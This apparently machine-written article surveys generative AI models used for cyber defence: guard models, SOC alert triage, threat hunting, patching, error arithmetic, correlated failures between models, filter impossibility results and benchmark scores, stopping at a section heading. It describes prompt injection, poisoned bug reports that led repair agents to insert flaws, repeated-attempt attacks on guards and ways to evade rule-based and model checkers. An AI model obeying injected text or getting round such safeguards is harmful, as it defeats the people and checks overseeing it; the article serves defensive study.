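# Generative AI models as defences against attack, and how reliable they are in that role

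## How generative models are used to stop attacks

Generative AI models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help defend computers against attack. They screen the text that people send to other AI systems, sort security alerts, search logs for signs of intruders, and find and repair flaws in software. Several governments, some security firms and the companies that build the models expect this to prevent attacks, or at least to make successful ones rarer.

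Claims about how much AI helps defenders vary in strength. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a jointly signed open letter, says AI advances are "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses". OpenAI goes further in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), where it is "confident that advanced AI can shift the balance toward defense rather than offense". Its co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender’s Window* that the internet could become "more secure than it has ever been". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has given selected organisations access to a model that finds software flaws, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents the scheme as a step toward a "durable advantage" for defenders. The security vendors Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks joined at the launch. Pete Luban of AttackIQ, which sells tests of security controls, says in ITPro's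 *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* that a planned British system could help the country "respond before attackers gain momentum".

Governments use much the same language. According to a White House readout (2026), US federal agencies are adopting AI products to "defend Federal networks and deter intrusions at scale". The US government promises tools that will "detect, divert, and deceive threat actors" in its cyber strategy, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wants its national system to make major hacks "dramatically less likely", in the words of The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026). New Zealand's NCSC makes the most modest claim. Its *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that AI can help defenders protect systems "at scale and pace", but that the best defence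 is still effective security controls.

Most of these statements are conditional forecasts. Brockman's depends on companies acting decisively and improving their security fundamentals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, also warns that the same technology could shift the advantage to attackers. Its plan includes fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, which does not exist yet, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a financial interest, since they sell access to the models they recommend. The claim may still be true, but it needs evidence from sources other than the announcements.

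### What a generative model is

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of data and uses them to produce similar material, such as text, computer code or images. The ones security teams use are mostly large language models. *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that developers train these models on exercises such as predicting the next word of a passage or restoring missing words. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, so the same model can judge an email, explain a log file or write a patch, depending on the instruction it receives.

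Older detectors are much narrower. A signature rule is a pattern that an analyst has written for a known attack, such as a particular sequence of bytes in a file, and the software flags whatever matches. It is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it cannot flag an attack for which nobody has written a signature. An anomaly detector is a classifier trained on records of normal traffic to flag departures from them. It can catch new attacks, but it raises many false alarms because plenty of unusual activity is harmless. It can also miss an intruder who imitates an ordinary employee.

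A generative model can assess a possible attack without a signature or a profile of one particular network. It can draw on general knowledge of how attacks work, and it can do things that no older detector does, such as request another log or propose a fix. However, its answer may be fluent but wrong, and may differ from one run to the next. Security work also carries its own risk, because the model receives the material it inspects through the same channel as its instructions, and an attacker may have written that material.

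A language model only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, context, checks and limits. An agent is a model that plans, uses tools and adjusts to the results inside a harness. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, describes an agent's work as a loop. An agent investigating a suspicious login, for example, reads the task, looks up what it has on the user, reasons about possible explanations, plans checks, picks a tool, runs it, reads the result and reviews its conclusion. It then either finishes or repeats the loop. Simple agents skip some of these steps.

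The harness also determines how much authority the model has. Shahriar and colleagues use four levels. At level 0 the system only makes recommendations. At level 1 it assists a human operator, at level 2 it carries out parts of a workflow but needs approval at critical points, and at level 3 it acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement. A level 1 assistant and a level 3 agent may run on the same model, so evaluating the model without considering its harness can be misleading.

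### Five defensive jobs

A defending model is a generative model whose output helps decide whether an attack is blocked, detected, investigated or repaired. These jobs have less in common than their shared technology suggests, mainly because a wrong output has very different consequences in each.

Many AI products use a guard model to screen the inputs or outputs of the main model. The guard model checks a user's message, a web page that the main model has fetched, or the main model's draft answer, and returns a verdict of pass or block, sometimes with a score or a reason. It checks partly for misuse, such as a request for working malware, and partly for prompt injection, which is text in the data a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. In a harmless example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a cake recipe that contains a line telling any AI to finish with the word "pineapple".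 If the summary ends in "pineapple", whoever wrote the recipe has controlled an output that the user should have controlled.

When a guard wrongly passes a hostile input, the main model receives it without warning. Guards can also wrongly block harmless requests from legitimate users, which happens easily in security work because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it "a major challenge" to make safeguards both strong and precise enough. As part of its response, Anthropic vets users, and in October 2026 it expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals access with reduced blocking. OpenAI supplements its front-end screening with offline monitoring, which may later find abuse that the screening missed.

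Purification tries to clean a hostile input. The input is usually an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In one common method, a generative model adds enough random noise to the image to mask the attacker's change, then reconstructs a clean image for the classifier. If the noise is too weak, the attacker's change survives, but if it is too strong, the model has to invent detail and may make even a harmless image look like something else. Either failure can cause a wrong label, and purification gives no warning because it outputs only an image.

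A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's logs and alerts and respond to intrusions. Its daily work is alert triage, which means deciding whether an alert reflects a real attack or harmless activity. The defending model receives the alert, surrounding logs and any intelligence about known attackers, and returns a judgement, a priority and often a written account of what seems to have happened. In CORTEX, one of the systems that Shahriar and colleagues describe, separate agents analyse behaviour, collect evidence and reason toward a verdict that an auditor can check. If the model escalates a harmless alert, an analyst loses time, and enough of these false alarms make the analyst less attentive to real ones. Dismissing a real attack is worse, because the model closes a case that another tool had correctly flagged.

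In threat hunting, a model searches logs for an intrusion that no alert has flagged. It returns suspicious events, a theory that connects them, or new detection rules for other software to run. ProvSEEK, another system in the survey, combines a store of threat knowledge with provenance graphs, which record which program started which process and touched which file. A false lead wastes an investigation. The harm from a miss is harder to estimate, because the intruder stays without anyone knowing and the organisation has a report that the search found nothing. A bad detection rule keeps producing errors after the hunt is over.

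The fifth job, and the one AI laboratories talk about most, is finding and repairing flaws in software. The model receives source code or a finished program, sometimes with a running copy to experiment on. It returns a description of a flaw, ideally with an input that triggers it, and perhaps a patch. A model can find flaws that automated tests miss. Anthropic's example is a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that such tests had run five million times. But false reports waste maintainers' time, and a bad patch can leave the flaw in place, break something that worked, or introduce a new flaw. One remedy is to build checks into the harness, the software around the model. Shahriar and colleagues describe a system for cloud computing that first tries its changes on an isolated replica and applies only the verified steps to the real environment.

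### What counts as preventing an attack

The claim that AI "stops attacks" may mean at least four things. Defenders may use AI to prevent an attack by blocking it before it takes effect, as when a guard model refuses a hostile input. They may use it to detect an attack that is under way or has already happened, or to limit the damage by cutting off an intruder who is already inside. They may also use it to remove a flaw before anyone exploits it, in which case there may never be an attack to observe.

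*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a short post from the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly distinguishes between hardening systems, improving detection and investigation, and automating response. Public claims often fail to keep these uses separate. In The Independent's account, the agents in GCHQ's system will "detect and flag threats", while the aim is to make serious hacks much less likely. A flag can only make a hack less likely if a person or another program acts on it before the intruder has finished.

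A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and it prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used that flaw. The Record reports that the NCSC expects a "patch wave", with new vulnerabilities coming to light faster than most organisations can fix them. A model that finds a thousand flaws may therefore prevent many attacks or hardly any, depending on how quickly patches are written and installed. The signatories of OpenAI's open letter seem to recognise this, since they ask security companies to measure progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly attacks are contained and whether fixes work, which are better measures than a count of flaws.

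### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any detector, generative or not, can flag an attack (a hit), let an attack through (a miss), flag a harmless event (a false alarm) or leave a harmless event alone (a correct dismissal). Suppose a security operations centre's model examines 1,000 events, of which 50 are attacks, and flags 60 events.

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 45 hits | 5 misses |
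| Harmless event | 15 false alarms | 935 correct dismissals |

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that the model flags (hits / (hits + misses)), here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Researchers also call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the model wrongly flags, here 15 out of 950, or about 1.6%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are real attacks, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, so the same model can have high precision in a test and much lower precision on a real network.

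Published figures do not always use these measures. *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* cites an experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, reached more than 95% accuracy at intrusion detection with only a few labelled examples. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the made-up SOC above, a detector that never flags anything would be 95% accurate and catch no attacks, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what share of events were attacks. Shahriar and colleagues report 92% precision and 98% recall for a system that turns threat reports into cloud detection rules, but those rates count candidate rules rather than intrusions caught.

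The four outcomes are not enough to assess repair and purification. A patch has to stop the exploit and leave the software working, and purification succeeds if the classifier then labels the cleaned image correctly.

### How a defending model fails

The simplest failures are ordinary errors that involve no attacker. Shahriar and colleagues name alert fatigue from false positives as the main recurring problem in defensive systems, along with contradictory threat intelligence and findings invented by auditing tools. Better models, more context and a second check can reduce these errors.

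An attacker can also deliberately try to make a model produce the wrong output, either by prompt injection or simply by making an intrusion look like a routine backup. Prompt injection works because models fail to keep directives separate from the content they apply to, which Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*. The attacker does not need access to the model. In one experiment described in Shahriar and colleagues' survey, researchers wrote misleading bug reports for program-repair agents, and the agents produced patches that passed the software's tests but added serious security flaws.

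A defending model can also do harm through its own actions. It might disconnect a hospital's appointment server because of a false alarm, or install a fix that brings down the service it was meant to protect. A mistaken model can do this only if it has the authority to act, and most defensive systems currently have little. Shahriar and colleagues find that the great majority keep a human in the loop and that models may usually act alone only on low-risk tasks. There is pressure to give models more authority. According to ITPro, the NCSC wants AI that system owners can authorise to make "safe, reliable, and significant real-time changes".

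Xu and colleagues sort threats by origin: defects inside the agent, outside adversaries, and the agent's interactions with its surroundings. Harm through the model's own actions can fall into more than one of these categories, since either an honest error or a deception can cause it. It deserves separate treatment because it has a different remedy, which is to take away the model's authority to act. Doing so limits the damage even when nobody knows how to make the model err less often, but it also gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

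A reliability test is a weaker guide to future performance when people try to deceive the model. A program that reads postcodes on envelopes has to cope with bad handwriting, but hardly anyone writes badly to defeat it. If it misreads 1% of a fair sample, it will probably misread about 1% of next month's post. A defending model's error rate is harder to predict because some of its inputs come from an adaptive attacker, one who knows a defence is present and designs the attack against it. A pupil is a simple example of an adaptive attacker if he learns that the school's web filter blocks any page containing the word "games" and looks for pages that spell it "g4mes". The filter will miss those pages even if it blocked every page in the supplier's test.

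Attackers don't need to know much about the system either. Shahriar and colleagues report that most of the attacks on AI agents in their survey succeed with black-box access, meaning that the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. An attacker needs only one phrasing that gets through, and can reuse it until someone notices. Attackers can also raise the false-alarm rate, for instance by flooding a SOC with harmless activity that looks alarming, which delays investigation of the real intrusion. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of old attacks is therefore usually an upper limit on the model's detection rate against an adaptive attacker, who can reuse the old attacks and will switch to new ones only where they work better.

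## What calculation alone shows about errors and shared blind spots

A security team can calculate a good deal about the limits of any defending model before it tests anything, if it knows the model's error rates, how rare attacks are and how many tries an attacker gets. To calculate how much a second safeguard adds, the team also needs to know whether the two safeguards make the same mistakes.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

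Precision depends on three quantities: the base rate *a*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Of all events, a fraction *a* × *d* are attacks that the model flags, and a fraction (1 − *a*) × *f* are harmless events that it flags anyway. So:

precision = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

When attacks are very rare, *a* is tiny and 1 − *a* is close to 1, so even a small *f* can produce far more false alarms than hits. People tend to overlook this when they interpret an alarm or a medical test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

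Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to an imaginary small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be.

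A larger example gives the same result. Suppose a SOC sees 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its model has a 97% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Those figures sound excellent. But the model flags 97 attacks and 9,999 harmless events, 10,096 in all, so its precision is just under 1%. At a minute per flag, the day's queue would take 168 hours to read. Perfect detection would add only three hits and leave precision just under 1%, whereas a lower false-alarm rate makes an enormous difference:

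| False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 1,000 | 8.8% |
| 0.01% | 97 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 97 | 10 | 91% |

For 50% precision, the model can raise at most one false alarm per hit. With 97 hits, that allows 97 false alarms among 999,900 harmless events, a rate near 0.01%. A small test can't confirm a rate that low. If a model raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless events, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which in this SOC would mean a precision of about 3%.

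The result also depends on what counts as an event, which is partly a design choice. If software first groups the million records into 10,000 sessions, 100 of them hostile, the same error rates give a precision of about 49%. But the error rates might change, because a long session has more chances to contain something odd.

A cheaper detector often raises the alerts, and a generative model then triages them. Suppose the model re-examines the 10,096 flags with the same 97% and 1% rates. It confirms 94 attacks and 100 harmless events, so precision rises from 1% to 48%, but three more attacks are missed. This assumes that the model's errors are independent of the detector's. But the harmless events in the queue resembled attacks closely enough for the detector to flag them, and the model may confirm them for the same reason. If it wrongly confirms half of them, precision is under 2% and the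 second stage has achieved very little.

### Repeated attempts

If each try independently gets past a defence with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a guard model that blocks 99% of hostile inputs, *p* is 1%, so an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding within 69 tries and about a 95% chance within 300. If the guard blocks 99.9%, the chance within 300 tries falls to about 26%, but it rises to about 95% within 3,000.

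Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran the same automated attack more than once against an unprotected language model, using 100 harmful requests. Separate runs tended to succeed and fail on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete agreement. An average success rate can therefore hide the fact that the attack succeeds easily on some requests and almost never on others.

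When some goals are easier to reach than others, repeated tries at a randomly chosen goal always have a lower chance of at least one success than independent tries with the same average success rate. Suppose 1% of an attacker's possible goals are reachable on every try and the rest never are. Then 300 tries at a randomly chosen goal have the same 1% chance of success as one try. If half the goals have a 2% chance per try and the other half have none, at least one of 300 tries succeeds about 50% of the time. However, an attacker who is free to switch goals will move toward the easy ones, and an adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so *p*, the chance of success per try, may rise as the tries go on.

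Rate limits reduce the number of tries per day. At ten a day, 300 tries take a month, which helps if the defenders use that time to notice the attempts or fix the weakness. Account bans limit the total number of tries per account. If a provider closes an account after three blocked tries, an attacker with one account has only about a 3% chance of getting through, and would need 100 accounts to make 300 tries. The ban's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to get accounts.

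Bans also affect legitimate users. If three blocks close an account and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a customer who sends 300 harmless requests has about a 58% chance of wrongly losing the account. The risk is presumably higher for a security researcher whose ordinary questions look hostile. Bans do little against prompt injection through a web page or email, because whoever wrote the text may have no account to close, although that attacker also gets less feedback about what worked.

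This arithmetic can sometimes favour defenders. An intruder usually has to take several steps after getting in, and if a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each of ten steps, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one. But independence is doubtful here too, because a monitor that misclassifies the intruder's first step as routine administration may well misclassify the second the same way.

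### When builder and checker share blind spots

Organisations add a second safeguard because they expect it to catch what the first missed. If a programmer, human or machine, introduces a flaw in 21% of tasks, and a checker misses 21% of flaws, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that flaws get through in 4.4% of tasks. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) explains why this estimate is usually too low, using a model that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985 for programs written in several versions. Ghanem is concerned with software pipelines in which one family of generative models writes, defends and tests the code.

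For each input *x*, such as a function to write, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder makes a flaw, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. On any given input the two errors are independent, so a flaw escapes with probability *b*(*x*)*t*(*x*). The average over all inputs is:

P(escape) = E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

E stands for an average over inputs. The covariance, Cov(*b*, *t*), is positive if inputs that are hard for the builder also tend to be hard for the checker, and negative if they tend to be easier for the checker.

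Suppose half the inputs are easy, with *b* = *t* = 0.02, and half are hard, with *b* = *t* = 0.4. Both averages are 0.21, so if the errors were independent, flaws would escape on 0.21 × 0.21, or 4.4%, of inputs. They actually escape on 0.04% of the easy inputs and 16% of the hard ones, an average of 8.0%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points is the covariance of *b* and *t*. This can happen even if the builder and checker share no code and exchange no information, because it only requires that they find the same inputs hard.

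Now suppose the checker is good at the hard inputs and bad at the easy ones, so that *t* is 0.02 where *b* is 0.4, and 0.4 where *b* is 0.02. Its average miss rate across inputs is still 21%, but only 0.8% of inputs produce an escape. You can't tell these two situations apart from the checker's score alone, even though one lets through ten times as many flaws as the other.

Ghanem argues that shared origins increase the covariance. Models trained on the same public code tend to treat the same patterns as normal. If one model writes an insecure pattern for that reason, another with the same training will probably pass it in review.

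To measure the effect, Ghanem defines the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = observed escape rate / (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate on independently seeded flaws)

Seeded flaws are ones that testers planted without using the builder. A ρ of 1 indicates independence, a value above 1 indicates shared failures, and a value below 1 means the checker is unusually good at catching this builder's mistakes. In the example with matching weaknesses, ρ is 8.0 / 4.4, or about 1.8. Dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws (38%) by its miss rate on seeded flaws (21%) gives the same number.

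A tester would collect the builder's output, identify the flawed items, and count how many of those the checker passes. The tester would then run the checker on seeded flaws and on flawless controls. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ separately for each class of fault, since a checker might be independent of a builder on memory errors but share its blind spots about user permissions. He also recommends measuring again whenever either model changes, and keeping the test items secret because an attacker who knew them could optimise against them.

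Choosing suitable seeded flaws is difficult. If they are cruder than the builder's own, the checker will find them more easily and ρ will come out too high, but ρ cannot be calculated without them. For example, *Broken by Default* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed their own code after a formal tool had proved it vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of the 89 vulnerable programs, a miss rate of 21.3%. That rate is worrying, but calculating ρ would also require the same models' miss rate on comparable flaws from another source.

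On a live network nobody has a complete list of the real attacks, which makes shared errors even harder to count. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) offer a partial solution in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and the tester doesn't need the right answer to know it. The method gives only a lower bound on shared errors, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

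### How far language models' errors coincide

The classic evidence on shared mistakes comes from an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-launch decision program. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed an entry test.

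In a million further cases, two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. When the task called for the smallest circle that encloses three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference.

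When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, mean failures still fell from 387 to 131 per million. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

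Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. The share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Using different prompts hardly helped, and the most reliable pair of models did no better than the stronger of the two alone.

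Multiple-choice tests show the same tendency outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Such a judge is a checker in Ghanem's sense, and is likely to be most lenient toward a builder from the same family.

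The evidence that models share errors is solid, but it's less clear whether they share more of them as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across companies, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models. But in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The multiple-choice studies mainly measured whether two models gave the same wrong answer, whereas Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same test, regardless of how they failed it. All three studies also used models that newer ones have since overtaken.

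There is less evidence about security flaws specifically. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models, given identical requests for small automation scripts, produced largely the same vulnerabilities in the same places. Only three flaws were unique to one model. These results concern *b*, the builder's errors. They suggest that having a different model write the code won't remove the flaws, but they don't establish that a reviewing model would miss them.

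Ghanem reports no new experiment, and writes that nobody has directly measured whether models that build, defend and test software fail together across all three roles. Related results on pairs of programs and on models as judges suggest that they do, but he calls this a hypothesis. He says that a ρ indistinguishable from 1 when the builder and checker come from the same model family would refute it.

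### Checks that fail differently

The most promising way to lower ρ is to use a checker that isn't a language model. A static analyser applies fixed rules to source code, a sanitiser stops a running program when it misuses memory, and a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. None of them relies on a learned sense of normal code, so they can catch memory errors, crashes and known insecure patterns that a builder and a reviewing model both miss. But they cannot help much with faults that can only be recognised by knowing what the software is for. For example, a billing system that lets any customer read any other customer's invoices may run without crashing or misusing memory.

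A formal proof covers every possible input for the property it addresses, which testing cannot do. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. The proof depends on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware, and on the specification itself, but not on anyone's intuition about the code. If the specification omits the requirement that invoices be private, the code could satisfy it and still leak them. Analysers, provers and models that check code against the specification will not catch that mistake, however many are used, so Ghanem leaves authority over the specification with a person.

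*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much it helps to add a different kind of checker. Fixed rules and several language-model judges screened 1,119 labelled actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should have been blocked. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the bad actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

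The rules are brittle in other ways, however. They missed 52.9% of the actions in a collection from areas they did not target. Yang's test also did not include an adaptive attacker, and he notes that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. So the rules and judges are nearly independent on his collection of cases, but an attacker who aims at both layers could remove that independence.

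Using a model from another developer helps less than one might expect. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models' internal states. This is because joint error also depends on how often each model errs. If one checker misses 10% of attacks and another misses 5%, both miss the same 0.5% of attacks when their errors are independent, and the same 5% in the worst case. A more accurate checker lowers both figures, while a more diverse but less accurate one may make no difference. Ghanem points out that rival companies train on much of the same public data, so a different brand is weak evidence of independence.

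Correlations between pairs of checkers aren't enough to predict how a larger panel will do. Three checkers that each miss half of all flaws can look independent in every pair, yet all three might miss the same flaw a quarter of the time, or never. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the same mathematical point and reports that the models in a large group were all wrong together on 5.2% of questions in a mathematics test, but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions. No method of choosing among the models' answers can produce a correct one when all of them are wrong.

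It can be hard to tell whether checkers fail together because they resemble each other or because some cases are hard for all of them. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure. The cause matters because replacing one model with another won't help with cases that all of them get wrong.

Extra checks also cause more false alarms, because any one of them can block a harmless request. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards separately and calculated that the full stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. Attacks also got through the full stack more often than calculated wherever the test was precise enough to detect a difference.

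### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A few researchers have tried to prove that some filters cannot work at all. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that inspects prompts before they reach a language model. Their main theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts with two properties. The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

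The theorem makes the cryptographic assumption that some puzzles take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the main model and cannot see inside it, which is realistic, since guard models are often smaller and cheaper than the models they protect. The larger limitation is that the theorem concerns a specially constructed model. Ball and colleagues accept that this model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that looked like a theoretical edge case until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason to look for such prompts in ordinary models, but it doesn't show that they exist there.

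Ball and colleagues prove related results for slower filters, if the main model cooperates with the attacker, and for filters that inspect outputs, if the harm in an output is itself hard to recognise. They conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe, which the theorems support if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model. The theorems do not show how often a filter on an existing model will fail. The main theorem also does not rule out a filter that is as powerful as the model it protects, or one that can read the model's internal workings, although the first is expensive to run and raises the question of who checks the filter.

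*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts cannot have all three of these properties: it is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites; it leaves safe prompts unchanged; and it makes every output safe. Any two are possible together. The conflict arises at the border between safe and unsafe prompts. Because the defence must leave safe prompts next to the border unchanged, continuity means it must also leave prompts on the border unchanged.

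A prompt exactly on the border poses little threat, and proving that a whole region stays unsafe requires a further condition on how steeply risk rises beyond the border. A designer can also give up one of the properties. For example, a filter that blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one gives up continuity, and a defence that rewrites some harmless prompts may be tolerable if the user still gets a useful answer.

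Both papers are about guarantees against every attack. Theorists have also proved some positive guarantees, known as certified robustness, but only for precisely limited changes to an input. These results neither guarantee nor rule out a filter that blocks 99.9% of hostile prompts. The value of such a filter would depend on how many tries an attacker gets and on what the main model is allowed to do in response to a prompt that gets through.

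## Benchmark tests of detecting and investigating intrusions

Published scores for language models that detect or investigate intrusions range from 3.8% to more than 97%. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), their employer, and found that it recognised 97.1% of real attacks. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), also from April 2026, found that the best of five leading models flagged only 3.8% of the malicious events in a set of logs. Differences between the models probably explain little of this gap, because other researchers have got both high and low scores from the same model. The scores depend more on how much help the test gives, what the model has to produce and how strictly the testers mark it.

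### From judging an alert to hunting without one

The AWS agent triages alerts from another detector, so it starts with an indication of where to look. It can query CloudTrail, the log of actions taken in an AWS account, before it gives one of only two possible verdicts.

In Chona and colleagues' test, the model searches a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records by writing queries. The records come from recordings of 106 attack procedures, with the times shifted and the names disguised. The model receives no alert and no count of the malicious events, and it scores only by submitting their exact timestamps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 3.8%, and no model found every malicious event in any run.

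*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on an easy task and a hard one. In the easy task, a model received an alert and a short recording of network traffic, and said whether the alert was true or false. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 98 out of 100 right. In the hard task, a model received evidence such as a copy of a computer's memory, and answered questions about what the attacker had done. GPT-5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly in an average case, but got every question right in only 5 of 25 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, getting every question right in 8 cases.

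For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke into ten cloud machines and asked 23 models to investigate. Each model received a copy of the machine's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to report what had happened and plan the repair. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions triggered alerts. The models followed up the alerts well but rarely searched the rest of the disk. Their average detection score was 75.4% for the intruder's files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder keep access after a restart or a clean-up. Some of these, such as a scheduled task that reinstalls the malware later, may not trigger any alert.

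*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used version 1 of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a public competition from the log-software company Splunk. It has 31 scored questions about two intrusions at a fictional company. The model must write its own log searches, but each question specifies what to look for, and 23 of them come with answers to earlier questions. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points.

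| Test | What the model gets | What it must do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begimher and colleagues | An alert and access to cloud logs | Judge the alert and report the evidence | 97.1% of attacks recognised |
| Jajodia and colleagues, triage | An alert and a short traffic recording | Say whether the alert is true or false | 98 of 100 alerts judged correctly |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Logs, specific questions and some earlier answers | Answer each question | 93.9% of points |
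| Wang and colleagues | A hacked machine's disk, alerts and scan results | Find all the damage and plan the repair | 72.4% of marks |
| Jajodia and colleagues, investigation | Evidence files and a series of questions | Answer every question in a case | 8 of 25 cases |
| Chona and colleagues | A large log database | Give the time of every malicious event | 3.8% of events |

Models score lower on tests that require them to find more for themselves. CyberSOCEval, a 2025 test, is at the easy end, since Jajodia and colleagues describe it as using multiple-choice questions about threat reports. Security practitioners complain that such tests reward knowledge rather than investigation. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, an article from the organisers of a security conference, says that a model may recognise a malicious command, but that threat hunting is "investigation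 under uncertainty". Multiple-choice tests can still rule out a model that lacks the basic knowledge, but they provide very little evidence of whether a model would find the command among 100,000 log records.

### What counts as success

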